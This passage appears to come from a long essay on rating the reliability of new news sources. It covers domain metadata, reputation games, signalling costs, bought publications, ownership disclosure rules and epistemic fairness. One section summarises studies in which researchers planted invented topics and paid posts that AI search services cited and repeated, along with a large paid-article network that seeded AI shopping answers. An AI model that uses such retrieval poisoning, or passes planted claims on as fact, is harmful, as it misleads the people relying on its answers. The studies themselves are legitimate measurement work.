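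A domain's name can also be a sign of phishing. A fake page works better if its address looks like a bank's or a delivery company's, and *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a brand name in 33.9% of the phishing domains it examined. Criminals could avoid some of these signs by buying domains one at a time and leaving them unused for months, but they would then spend more money and time on every domain they lose.

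Attackers can also avoid registering a domain by hacking somebody else's site. The phishing page then has the registration record and host of a legitimate owner, who may have bought the domain years ago. In *COMAR*, Maroofi, Korczyński and colleagues manually sorted 1,321 domains from phishing blocklists and 1,008 from a malware blocklist. Hacked sites made up 42% of the phishing domains and 57% of the malware domains. A rule against new domains would miss most hacked sites, and blocking the domain would penalize the hacked site's owner.

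Maroofi and colleagues also tested a simple rule that classed a blocklisted domain as registered by criminals if it was under three months old or contained a famous brand name, and as hacked otherwise. The rule was right 85% of the time, but it misclassified 27% of the domains registered by criminals as hacked because they were older and had no brand in the name. It can also misclassify hacked domains as registered by criminals. In a separate set of 18,810 hacked sites, 12% were hacked within three months of registration.

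Their own classifier reached 97% accuracy on the phishing set, largely by examining the site's content. The strongest signs of a legitimate site that had been hacked were many working internal links, many web technologies and a home page with plenty of text, all of which take effort to build. When they removed the content features, the error rate rose to as much as 16% for phishing and 30% for malware, so metadata alone was not enough even in security.

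### How an unreliable outlet differs from a phishing page

The owner of an unreliable news site has much less reason to abandon its domain. Publishing false stories rarely gets a domain shut down, so the owner can keep the same one for years and build up readers, links and search traffic. In time, the site's registration record will look like any other established publisher's. A rule against new domains can catch such a site only in its first months, and it also flags honest newcomers, who may have no way to start except on a new domain.

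An outlet also needs only one domain, so it may leave no trace of bulk buying. The network of false Quebec papers is an exception. Metadata should work best on operations like that one, which produce many sites cheaply. It is less useful against a single publisher who sincerely believes a false theory and runs a well-built site.

News sites are also harder to label than phishing pages. A page that imitates a bank's login form is phishing no matter who judges it, and security firms can usually confirm this within days. A news outlet may report council meetings accurately and vaccines badly, so its label depends on which stories a rater reads and how many errors the rater allows. Without clear labels, a designer cannot be sure of the group's average, which the formula above requires. Classifiers have to be tested on news sites to find out whether they come close to the phishing results there.

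## The case for making new sources wait or pay, and what happens when trust can be bought

A rating system can judge newcomers by the record of similar sources only if it has data on how those sources behaved. But it has a reason to distrust newcomers even without that data, and even if they are as honest as anyone else. If a publisher with a bad record can easily start again under a new name, the bad record is no punishment. New names must therefore start with less trust than old ones, or publishers will have little reason to keep an old name clean.

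*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines how people in online communities can escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new identity. In one example, a woman told an eating-disorder chat group invented stories about her illness and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another group, where again nobody knew her history. A publisher of false stories can also start again for the price of a new domain.

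### A game with disposable names

Friedman and Resnick model a large community whose members meet in random pairs, round after round. Each pair plays a prisoners' dilemma, and a player scores points as follows:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

At the end of each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Anyone can look up the full history of a name. But players can change names for free, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

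If names were permanent, cooperation would be stable. Players would cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated without cause in the previous round. A player who cheated would gain 1 point but lose 2 in the next round, when the new opponent retaliated. If new names are free, a player can take the extra point and change names to avoid the retaliation.

The players could all agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, which in theory would deter everyone. In a large community, though, one malicious player or one mistyped key would end cooperation for all of them.

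What does work is for newcomers to "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran with a clean record, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran cheats with probability q. A veteran who cheats in any other situation and then changes names has to pay the dues again. That costs 2 points if the next opponent is a veteran who cheats. It costs 1 point if the next opponent is a newcomer, because the player has lost the right to cheat newcomers. Since a share α of opponents are newcomers, the average cost is q(2 − α), and the player is still in the game to pay it with probability 1 − α. Setting this equal to the 1 point gained by cheating gives the lowest q that deters it, if the community is large and mistakes are rare:

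q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

Suppose 10% of the players leave each round, so the average player stays for ten rounds. Then q is about 0.58, and a newcomer scores about −0.05 on average in the first round instead of 1. Players who stay recover some of this loss by cheating later arrivals. The average loss over a player's whole time in the game is about 0.53 points out of 10, or 5%. If 20% left each round, it would be 11%. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players sometimes make mistakes, no stable pattern of play does noticeably better.

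Newcomers are treated poorly because this stops veterans from cheating and starting again under a new identity. The treatment doesn't depend on the newcomers' character. They have done nothing wrong, and all the players have the same incentives.

Dues take many forms outside the game. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and when people trade Magic: The Gathering cards online, the trader without a reputation sends the card first. For the town paper, the dues might be several months of low search rankings. Dues can also drive honest people away. After a support group for parents of premature babies discovered an impostor, its members began asking people to prove they were such parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

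The game differs from news publishing in two important ways. In the game, a veteran is a name with a clean record of play, whereas an old domain may never have published anything. Everyone in the game also sees every act of cheating. If fact-checkers catch only one false story in ten, a publisher loses its good name a tenth as often, and the dues have to be about ten times as high to deter the same lie. Honest newcomers would face those higher dues too.

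### Entry fees and names that cannot be replaced

An entry fee is a more direct form of dues. It wastes less than mistreating newcomers, because someone else receives the money. But a fee that deters a rich cheat may be far too high for an honest person with little money.

Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with a game in which each unit of the fee takes 1 point from a poor player and 0.01 points from a rich one. If 10% of players leave each round, the fee must be about 111 units to stop a rich player from cheating for 1 extra point. That fee would take about 111 points from a poor player, who can expect only about 10 from the whole game and so would never join. Friedman and Resnick conclude that the best available fee will often shut out some players and still fail to deter the richest ones.

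They prefer a name that its owner cannot replace. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and issues one pseudonym per person for a given community. A cryptographic method called a blind signature keeps the pseudonym private. It is like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never sees. People can still use ordinary, disposable names, but others will then distrust them. People with permanent names can trust one another from the first meeting, because a cheat cannot get a second permanent name.

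Ford and Strauss, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, likewise blame bad behaviour online on disposable identities rather than anonymity. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receive one online identity.

Domain names have no such limit. An identity check like DNS Belgium's connects a domain to a person, but the same person can register another domain tomorrow, or set up a company to do it.

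### When waiting separates honest from dishonest

Waiting periods and fees are useful as signals only if honest and dishonest publishers respond to them differently. The economist Michael Spence analysed this problem in 1973, using education as the example. A degree can help employers identify productive workers even if it teaches them nothing, provided that less productive people find it too costly to obtain. For websites, the condition has two parts:

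- For an honest source, the feature costs less than the source gains from being trusted.
- For a dishonest source, the feature costs more than the source gains from being trusted.

Suppose a search engine gives full trust only to domains that are at least a year old. Full trust is worth $4,000 a year to an honest outlet that means to publish for ten years. An operator of a hundred disposable sites earns $300 from each one before raters catch it. A domain costs $10 a year. These figures are invented, but they show what the condition requires:

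| | Honest outlet | Operator of 100 disposable sites |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from full trust | $36,000 (nine years) | $30,000 |
| Cost of waiting a year | $4,010 (lost income and one domain) | $1,000 (100 domains) |
| Extra cost of a year's real reporting | $0 (it does this anyway) | $200,000 ($2,000 a site) |

Waiting a year is worthwhile for both the honest outlet and the operator, so domain age doesn't separate them. The wait even costs the outlet four times as much, because it is trying to reach readers during that year while the operator's domains sit unused. The operator only has to wait for the first batch, and can then register a new batch every year so that old domains are always ready. Keeping a domain costs $10 a year, so the operator would have to hold it for 30 years before spending the $300 it earns.

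Requiring a year of real reporting would separate honest publishers from the dishonest operator, who would have to spend $200,000 to earn $30,000. But somebody has to check that the reporting is real, because if the search engine only counts articles, the operator can generate them with software for almost nothing. Age is therefore a good signal when it reflects a period of observed honest publishing, which is close to a track record.

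Domain age can still catch the many operators who don't plan ahead. It was among the four most important features in Hranický and colleagues' phishing data, even though holding a domain until it ages is cheap. It could become less useful if more systems penalised new domains, since criminals would then have more reason to wait.

### The cost of looking established

Hounsel and colleagues argue that the features in their disinformation classifier give defenders an advantage because faking many of them takes time or money. An operator who wants an old domain has to plan well ahead or buy one. Longer registrations, certificates from reputable issuers and better hosting cost money. An operator could also drop words such as "news" from the site's address to avoid suspicion, but the site might then seem less credible to readers.

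They concede that some features are easy to change, such as the site's WordPress theme (its ready-made design). WordPress plug-ins, which are about as easy to change, rank fourth among the classifier's 33 features, while their main example, domain age (the time since registration), ranks 21st. So the classifier may be easier to evade than that example suggests.

Hounsel and colleagues did not test whether operators would pay these costs, which probably depends on how many sites an operator runs. An extra $200 a year per site for hosting would be a serious expense for someone with a hundred short-lived sites, but a small one for a publisher with a single popular site.

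### Buying an established name

An operator can also avoid the wait by buying a name someone else has built up. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which bought established online publications and filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by their count. They found plagiarism, invented facts and fake authors with false credentials. The company said in 2025 that its sites had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders can't easily verify.

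The purchased sites included VegOut, Silicon Canals and Space Daily, and they often appeared at the top of the personalised "For You" page in Google News. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026), a follow-up by Dupré and Christian, reported that Google gave only a generic comment when they first asked about the sites. Google appeared to act after they published their investigation, and the company that had bought the sites then stopped publishing, at least for the time being.

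A rule based on domain age would have favoured these sites, because a sale does not reset the creation date. MBFC awards a point for ten years in existence, which has the same problem unless its reviewers notice the sale and rate the site again. Palo Alto Networks treats a change of owner like a new registration, but only for 32 days.

Since March 2024, Google's spam policies have prohibited one version of this practice, which Google calls "expired domain abuse". It means buying a domain that the previous owner let lapse and filling it with material of little value, mainly to benefit from the old site's search ranking. That definition may not cover a company that buys a working publication and keeps its name and subject, although Google has a separate rule against mass-produced pages of little value. Journalists uncovered the problem in the Brown Brothers case.

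People also buy and sell old social media accounts. An opinion piece in the Press Herald put the price of a verified account from 2009 at about $900, and compared owning one to putting down a $900 deposit with every post. An owner who loses the account for misbehaving loses that money, but anyone with $900 can buy the same standing without having earned it through good behavior.

The price then works like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee. If an old domain also cost $900, the operator who earns $300 a site would not buy one. But the owner of the false Quebec papers, who made about $1,300 a month, would earn that back in three weeks.

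Reputations can keep some value even when names are bought and sold. Friedman and Resnick cite two models by the economist Steven Tadelis. In one, skilled owners may sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a name a weaker signal but still a useful one. In the other, owners who plan to leave keep behaving well because they hope to sell. That hope may give a publication's readers some protection before a sale, but it does little for them afterwards.

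### How the padlock lost its meaning

The padlock that browsers used to show next to a web address became too cheap and easy to get to be a useful signal. It only meant that the connection was encrypted, but banks and security advisers told people for years to look for it. It was also some evidence that a site was legitimate, because the certificate behind it usually took money and effort to obtain.

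Around 2016, a non-profit called Let's Encrypt began automatically issuing free encryption certificates to websites. Browser makers were also pressing every site to use encryption. In the third quarter of 2018, the security firm PhishLabs found that 49% of phishing sites showed the browser padlock for encrypted connections, up from 25% a year earlier. Google replaced the padlock with a neutral icon in Chrome in 2023, explaining that nearly all phishing sites now had it.

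Free certificates made the web safer by protecting data in transit. But a feature shared by nearly every honest site and nearly every phishing site has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Hounsel and colleagues found that certificate features, including details beyond whether a site has a certificate, added little to their classifier.

Good hosting could also stop helping to distinguish sources if a cheap package put every customer on the same network as large publishers. A designer who relies on such features needs to keep checking how much a source must pay to get them.

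### Whether AI search makes newcomers wait

AI search services write answers from web pages they retrieve and cite. If these services made new sources wait, new claims from unknown authors would rarely appear in the answers.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten services in April 2026. They invented a concept that had not appeared on the web and posted articles about it on nine established publishing platforms that the services tended to cite. They also posted articles about an invented product and an opinion topic that was already widely discussed. Each article contained made-up details or phrases that the researchers could look for in the services' answers.

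| Topic | Services citing it within a week | Later answers citing it | Later answers repeating planted details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion topic | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The last two columns count answers only from the day a service first cited the topic, so they leave out services that never did. Of all answers in the week, 17.5% cited one of the articles. The eight services that cited the invented concept included ChatGPT, Google, Grok and Perplexity. DeepSeek cited none of the three topics.

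The invented concept probably did best because there was nothing else to cite. Liu, Hong and colleagues caution that the topics differed in several ways, so they could not isolate the cause. When they repeated the test with ten more invented topics, nine produced a citation or a planted detail on at least one service.

Where the researchers posted made a large difference. In five matched comparisons, an article on a platform the services often cited always appeared in answers before a similar article on a site they rarely or never cited. One of the less-cited sites, a blog the researchers hosted themselves, had no citations after a week, even with 40 posts.

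So AI search may make new sites wait, but it does not seem to make new authors wait. A post on a well-known platform benefits from the platform's standing, whoever wrote it. The town paper could therefore be worse off on its own domain than an anonymous author who posts the same story on a large platform. The evidence about new sites is thin, because it comes from one blog over one week, and the services may not have found the blog yet.

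People can also buy this kind of standing. Liu, Hong and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote another invented topic, and the firm published 13 posts within half an hour. The Chinese service Doubao cited one of them within the next hour. This was a single purchase, so it is weak evidence of how often such services succeed.

*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the practice on a much larger scale, in a network of 1,985 accounts, spread across three Chinese platforms, that had published about 466,000 apparently paid articles. Many of the accounts presented themselves as news outlets or experts, but on one platform they had a median of nine followers. When the researchers asked nine AI services the kinds of shopping questions the network targeted, between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network. The estimate depends on how strictly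 they attributed pages to the network, and the higher figure may include genuine coverage of its clients. The share would presumably be much lower for questions the network did not target.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, look more selective on popular topics. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. They scored the credibility of the cited sites from 0 to 1, using a combination of several sets of ratings. The cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all first-page results. But the top result alone scored higher than the cited sites, so the summaries' advantage depends on how far down the page a reader would have looked.

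On average, 29.8% of the sites cited in a summary did not appear on the first page of results, and these sites scored slightly higher than the cited sites that did. More than half of the sites in the sample were cited only once in 40 days, so the summaries do not rely only on a small group of famous sites.

The audit doesn't show whether Google makes new sites wait, because Xu and colleagues didn't measure the sites' ages. About 40% of the citations also had no credibility score. Many of these were to social media platforms or companies' own sites, but a new local paper would probably be unscored too.

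Rare searches are a harder test. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), ProPublica's Justin Elliott describes checking a Texas businessman's company shortly before publishing a story about him. The company's website claimed more than 850 employees and oil storage sites around the world. The company was legally registered, but the reporters found no trace of its executives, and its Texas phone numbers were also listed online for a baklava caterer and a taxi service. Someone had registered the domain that year through a firm that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.

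One of Google's AI Overviews nevertheless described the company as real, and another named it as a recent winner of an award it claimed on its website. Google told Elliott that there might be no high-quality information online for such uncommon searches. The hosting firm took the site down after Elliott asked about it.

Ranking new domains lower would not have helped here, because the only match for a search comes first whatever its score. The AI Overview would have had to give no answer or state that the claims came only from the company's own website, which was a few months old. A search for the town's water scandal would also find a single new site. Giving no answer would hide the story even if it were true, whereas naming the site and its age would let readers judge the claim for themselves.

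## The case for trusting sources that say who owns them

Requiring new sources to wait or pay favours publishers with time and money. Journalism-standards bodies, which write codes of practice for newsrooms, would rather judge an unknown source by what it discloses, because they think the age of a domain or the location of a server reveals little about how a newsroom behaves. A publisher who chooses to name an owner and an editor gives readers somebody to complain to or sue. The Journalism Trust Initiative, a voluntary standard for news outlets, sums up its disclosure rules as "Tell us who you are".

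A new outlet can disclose its ownership on its first day. The two laid-off reporters who may be behind the town paper, for example, could immediately post their names, funding and phone number on the site.

### What disclosure earns at NewsGuard

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria worth 100 points in total. A site gets either all or none of the points for each criterion.

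| Criterion | Points | What a newcomer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or seriously misleading content | 22 | Published articles |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Published articles |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 | In its first year, no clearly false claims |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | Published articles |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Published headlines |
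| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | A statement that readers can easily find |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | Clear labels, or no advertising |
| Identifies who is in charge | 5 | An editor's name and a way to make contact |
| Names its authors | 5 | Full names, with biographies or contact details |

NewsGuard's last four criteria, which cover disclosure, are worth 25 points in total. A site that met only those four would fall in the lowest band (0 to 39), labeled "Proceed with Maximum Caution". A site that met only the first five criteria would score 75, just enough for "Generally Credible".

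Disclosure matters most for sites with middling scores. An outlet that fails NewsGuard's criteria for responsible reporting and corrections but passes all the others scores 69.5, or "Credible with Exceptions". If it also hid its owner, editor and authors, it would lose another 17.5 points and score 52. NewsGuard calls any site below 60 unreliable, so the outlet's label would change without any change to its articles.

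The first five criteria require published work, but not a long record of it. A site passes the first if analysts have not found seriously misleading content. To pass the third, a site more than a year old must publish at least one correction a year, but a younger site needs none. The town paper could score 100 within weeks if its few stories met these criteria.

NewsGuard also contacts publishers before it fails them on a criterion, and counts more than 2,000 sites that have improved their practices as a result. A publisher can't respond to a bad mark for domain age in the same way. But NewsGuard's count includes both sites that became more careful and sites that only added a better "about" page.

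### A standard for newsrooms

In 2019, about 130 experts from the media, regulators and technology platforms wrote the Journalism Trust Initiative standard, a project started by Reporters Without Borders. An outlet that follows it must name its direct owners and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. It must also rank its revenue sources by size and disclose any political party in which an owner is active. The other half of the standard covers newsroom procedures, such as fact-checking and handling complaints.

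According to the Journalism Trust Initiative's *FAQ*, an outlet assesses itself against 130 criteria and can publish its answers as a "transparency report". It may then hire an accredited firm to audit it for a certificate, which lasts two years. The outlet must answer every mandatory question before publishing, but it can publish whatever the answers are, so the report alone is not evidence that the outlet meets the standard. An audit is better evidence, although the outlet pays the auditor.

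The Journalism Trust Initiative says that more than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries use the standard and that over 900 have published a report. Capacity4dev's *Brochure* lists CBC/Radio-Canada and Swissinfo among the users. Some donors, including the Thomson Foundation, consider certification when choosing which outlets to fund.

The Journalism Trust Initiative also encourages search engines and social media companies to use its data in their rankings. Yet its standard forbids treating non-participation as "a single indicator of non-trustworthy journalism". These aims are hard to reconcile, because ranking certified outlets higher pushes the others down.

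### What European law requires

The European Union has made disclosure a legal duty. Article 6 of its European Media Freedom Act, which it adopted in April 2024, has applied to professional outlets since 8 August 2025. They must publish:

- their legal name and contact details;
- the owners whose shareholdings give them influence over the outlet;
- their beneficial owners;
- the yearly amounts they receive from state advertising and from advertising by governments outside the EU.

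National authorities must collect the same information in public databases. According to the Act's preamble, readers need it to recognise conflicts of interest. For example, Maragoudaki (2026) records in *Media Capture Monitoring Report 2026* that the shipping and oil businessman Dimitris Melissanidis took a 51% stake in the Greek newspaper Efimerida ton Syntakton in September 2025. Its workers' cooperative had owned it until then. Anyone reading the paper's coverage of shipping would want to know about this change, which the age of its domain would not reveal.

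Governments have been slow to put the rules into practice. MediaLaws' *How to interpret the duties of media service providers* cites a 2025 survey in which only ten member states had disclosure laws that covered all media. Greece was one of them. In June 2026 it passed a law creating an ownership database, but Maragoudaki found that the database had not launched by autumn.

Article 18 gives outlets an incentive to disclose. An outlet can declare to a very large platform, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, that it meets four main conditions:

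- It publishes the ownership information that Article 6 requires.
- It is editorially independent of governments and political parties.
- It answers to a media regulator or follows a recognised self-regulatory code.
- It does not publish AI-generated material without human review or editorial control.

Before the platform removes or restricts that outlet's content for breaking the platform's terms, it must give its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply. The period can be shorter in a crisis, and the rule does not cover illegal content or action taken under certain duties to protect children and limit systemic risks. The rule does not give the outlet a higher ranking or guarantee that its content will stay up.

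The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) recommend a simple form with boxes to tick. Supporting documents are optional, and a platform should not reject a declaration because they are missing. A small newspaper can therefore complete the form easily, but so can a deceptive one. Platforms may look up owners in public databases, and fact-checking organisations can report declarations they think are false.

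*Lost and found* (Bergmann, 2026) compared the forms in March 2026 on behalf of European public broadcasters. Meta let an outlet declare all its accounts at once, while YouTube required one declaration per account. TikTok asked for a Word document by email, and Snapchat had no form at all. In April, the Media Board (2026), which brings together the EU's media regulators, urged platforms to introduce the forms as soon as possible. Platforms have since published their first figures on how often they restrict media content, but *Ein Privileg, das kaum ankommt* (Pitz, 2026) calls these figures incomplete. *Institutionalising platform dependence* (van Drunen, 2026) argues that the Act could strengthen platforms' power over journalism because it leaves them in charge of the procedure.

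### How registration records lost their owners

Until 2018, anyone who doubted an outlet's account of its ownership could check the domain's WHOIS record, which usually showed the owner's name, address, email and telephone number unless the owner paid for a privacy service. Many owners gave false details, but even these could link several sites to one operator.

Days before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect on 25 May 2018, ICANN adopted a temporary rule that let registrars withhold domain owners' personal details from the public. Many registrars applied it to customers everywhere, including companies, because that was simpler than working out whom the law protected. Interisle, a consulting firm, estimated in 2021 that WHOIS no longer identified the owners of about 87% of generic domains, up from 24% before the change. It concluded that registrars were hiding far more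 than the law required.

A newer EU law may restore some of this information. Article 28 of NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that member states had to write into national law by October 2024, requires registries and registrars to collect each domain owner's name, email address and telephone number. They must have and publish procedures for verifying these details, but the directive doesn't prescribe a method. They must also publish any data that is not personal, such as a company's name, and answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours. In May 2025, the Commission formally warned 19 of the governments that missed the deadline.

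Even full compliance would only establish who registered the domain. If the registrant is a company, the registry does not have to find out who controls that company.

### Outlets that hide for safety

Some honest outlets cannot safely name the people behind them. Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, a group of mostly anonymous citizen journalists, began reporting in 2014 on life in Raqqa, Syria, under Islamic State. Militants murdered several people connected with the group, some of them in Turkey. Outlets in exile may also have contributors and relatives at home who are still in danger. Russia declared Meduza, a Russian outlet based in Latvia, an "undesirable organisation" in 2023, so people inside Russia risk prosecution if they work for it or give it money. Meduza can name its editors abroad but has good reason to hide its sources and donors in Russia. Outlets for persecuted minorities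 can face similar risks.

The standards bodies accept this objection to different degrees. NewsGuard takes five points from an outlet that withholds its authors' names, even if naming them would put them in danger, and calls this "a weakness" of its system. If the outlet also had to hide its owner and editor, it would score at most 82.5. The Journalism Trust Initiative allows an outlet to withhold details for safety if it explains why as fully as it can. The European Union keeps an older rule that lets governments exempt beneficial owners from disclosure when it would expose them to risks such as kidnapping or violence.

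Exempting endangered outlets from naming their owners is fair, but a deceiver can also claim to be in danger. A trusted intermediary could check the owner's identity and keep it secret, much as in Friedman and Resnick's scheme for permanent pseudonyms, though the outlet would have to trust the intermediary with information that could get somebody killed.

A system can also give secrecy less weight where honest outlets have more reason to hide their owners. Suppose that 60% of unreliable outlets and 20% of reliable ones hide their owners, the same rates as for new domains in the thousand-site example. A hidden owner then raises the chance that an outlet is unreliable from 10% to 25%. In a country that jails journalists, perhaps half of the reliable outlets hide their owners. The ratio between the two rates then falls from 3 to 1.2, and a hidden owner raises the chance only to about 12%.

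MBFC's formula makes no such adjustment, so an endangered outlet can lose points twice, once for its country and again for its secrecy.

### Shell companies and paperwork

A deceiver can also satisfy a disclosure rule by naming a shell company, which is legally registered but does little or no business. This costs little more than setting up the company, whereas naming a real owner exposes the deceiver to lawsuits and lost advertising. Legal registration proves little, as Elliott found with the Texas businessman's company, so disclosure separates honest publishers from dishonest ones only if somebody checks it.

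Rules on beneficial ownership aim to close this gap, but outsiders have found ownership harder to check since November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened registers of beneficial owners to the general public. The court ruled that this access interfered with privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to journalists and others with a legitimate interest, and governments had until July 2026 to apply it. MediaLaws argues that the case for openness is stronger for media owners than for company owners in general. It recommends that governments monitor what outlets disclose and penalise those that give false information.

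Others object that disclosure rewards organisations with lawyers and administrators. This is a weak objection to a basic "about" page, which the town paper's reporters could write in an hour, but a stronger one to certification. The Journalism Trust Initiative estimates that the questionnaire takes a couple of hours, but gathering the evidence properly often takes days or weeks. The outlet then has to pay for the audit unless it can find a donor. Very small outlets get lighter rules and a cheaper audit, but two reporters covering a water scandal may still not have a week to gather the evidence.

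Some outlets can't meet the conditions. Liberties, a European civil rights group, points out that in many southern and eastern EU countries self-regulatory bodies do not exist, do not function or are not independent. An online paper there may have no suitable body to join. The European Commission accepts oversight by either a regulator or a self-regulatory body, but this helps broadcasters more than newspapers because many media regulators do not cover the press.

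### Whether disclosure predicts accuracy

There is little evidence that outlets with named owners are more accurate. The Journalism Trust Initiative bases its approach on the idea that transparent and responsible practices are more likely to produce reliable journalism. But in its standard, the initiative says that openness about ownership is likely to make an outlet more trustworthy "in the eyes of the public", which is a different claim because readers can trust an inaccurate outlet.

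*FNDaaS* (Papadopoulos and Markatos, 2022) found no statistically significant difference between fake and real news sites in how many other sites had the same owner. A site's membership in a group is therefore weak evidence on its own of whether it is fake, which makes sense because respectable newspaper chains also own many titles. The study did not test whether sites that name their owners are more accurate.

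A proper test would compare the error rates of outlets that name their owners with those of outlets that do not, using checkers who do not know which outlets name them. NewsGuard scores accuracy and ownership disclosure separately, so its data could be used for a rough comparison, but the same analyst judges both and may be more suspicious of a site that hides its owner. NewsGuard's total scores would be unsuitable because they already include points for disclosure.

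Some sources that say who owns them still publish false stories. Alex Jones never hid his control of Infowars, which claimed for years that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax. Because his control was public, the victims' families knew whom to sue, and they won more than $1 billion in damages in 2022.

Names may be more useful as leads than as points in a score. An editor who knows who runs the town paper can look up the reporters' earlier work, which gives the paper part of a track record, and can check whether the owner has a stake in a rival water company. If so, the disclosure would be a reason to check the story more carefully, even though a system that rewards openness would have raised the paper's score.

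## The case for starting every unknown source from the same point

People who favour an equal start object to giving a source points for a named owner or an old domain, because those points change its standing before anybody has checked a story. Suppose a town paper registered its domain three weeks ago and reports what a laboratory found in the water. Its reporters did nothing wrong by registering the domain recently, and the domain's age does not change what the laboratory found. A journalist can ring the laboratory to check. Until somebody does, supporters of an equal start argue, the paper should have the same standing as every other unchecked source.

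The case rests on fairness to the people behind a source, the limits of group statistics, and what happens to sources that nobody reads. The last argument is the strongest, but it supports giving new sources some attention more than giving them equal scores.

### Whether an outlet can suffer testimonial injustice

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Fricker (2007) says that a speaker suffers this kind of injustice when a hearer gives them too little credibility out of prejudice. In the central cases, the prejudice is against the speaker's social group. The main example comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, of rape. The evidence shows that he could not have done it, but the jurors can't bring themselves to believe him.

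This definition excludes many mistakes. Fricker accepts that hearers need stereotypes to make quick judgments, and that using one may be "entirely proper". An honest error is not an injustice either, even if it gives someone less credibility than they deserve. In one example, a philosopher looks up an academic online, mistakes him for a medic and discounts his opinion on ethics, although the academic is an ethicist in a medical department.

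By this standard, a rule against new domains is rarely a testimonial injustice. The owners of three-week-old domains are not a social group that people look down on, and a designer who overestimates the risk they pose has usually made an honest error. A rule against a language or a country comes closer, because those features give some indication of who the writers are. If a designer disliked the group and kept the rule despite contrary evidence, that would look like prejudice in Fricker's sense, and its victims would be the reporters rather than the website.

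Fricker also argues that credibility is not generally scarce. A hearer can believe everyone who deserves to be believed, so there is no puzzle about how to distribute credibility fairly. But only one page can come first in a list of search results, so a search engine has to divide attention among sources even if it rates each one's credibility correctly.

In *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, Maitra (2010) thinks Fricker's account covers too much. Maitra imagines Zara, who has more online news than she has time to read. Zara deletes an article because its author supports the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that she distrusts but knows little about. The author happens to be trustworthy on the subject. Maitra thinks Zara may harm herself by missing the article, but does the author no injustice because she never owed him a hearing. Jurors do owe a defendant a hearing, perhaps because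 of their role or because the defendant has so much at stake.

A reader who skips the town paper is in Zara's position. A search company has no special relationship with the paper either, but its decision affects thousands of readers and possibly the reporters' livelihoods. If high stakes create a duty, the company owes the paper more care than Zara owes the author. But it might meet that duty with a well-tested rule based on metadata, so fairness alone does not require starting every source from the same point.

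### When group statistics are not enough

A second argument is that the statistics, even if accurate, do not justify treating an individual as guilty. Bolinger (2020), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, discusses a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin hosted at the Cosmos Club. A woman handed him her coat check ticket and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the other black men there were attendants, so her guess that he was one may have been probable, but it still seems wrong of her to have made it.

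Courts face similar cases. Suppose 500 people are watching an event and only 25 paid. Any one spectator is 95% likely to be a gatecrasher, yet it seems wrong to fine somebody on that basis alone. It also seems wrong to hold a company liable for a bus accident merely because it owns 90% of the town's buses. But if two companies owned equal numbers of buses, testimony from an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time would seem to be enough to hold one of them liable.

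Bolinger explains these cases by separating confidence from acceptance. Accepting a claim means treating the question as closed and no longer looking for evidence. A person who has only statistical evidence may accept a claim only if being certain of it would not change the best course of action, taking into account the harm a mistake would do to others.

A filter can apply the same test. Suppose that showing an unreliable site does 10 units of harm and blocking a reliable one does 5. These figures are invented, but they show how the answer depends on the probability:

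| Chance that the site is unreliable | Expected harm of showing it | Expected harm of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (new domain in the thousand-site example) | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 98% (flagged domain in Hranický and colleagues' phishing test) | 9.8 | 0.1 |

Given how harmful each mistake is, blocking the site becomes the better choice when the probability passes one in three. At 25%, showing the site is better, so the operator can't act as if certain and block it. At 98%, blocking is better, as it would be if the operator were certain.

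A mistake also does more harm the more often people repeat it. Being mistaken for staff once is a small insult, but Bolinger argues that when many people make the same mistake about the same group, its members lose opportunities. Similarly, an outlet loses little if one mail filter marks it down, but it may lose most of its audience if search engines, advertisers and mail filters all penalise the same feature.

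Bolinger is more lenient about relying on signals that people can easily avoid. If Franklin had worn a staff uniform to a costume party, he would have had less reason to complain about the mistake. An honest publisher can avoid putting a bank's name in its site's address, but a new newspaper usually can't avoid having a new domain. Cheap hosting is somewhere in between, because avoiding it means paying more.

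There may also be no single statistic to use. The town paper is a new domain, a local news site and a customer of a mass-market host, and each of these groups has a different share of unreliable members. Bolinger points out that nobody can get a probability for an individual without first justifying the choice of group.

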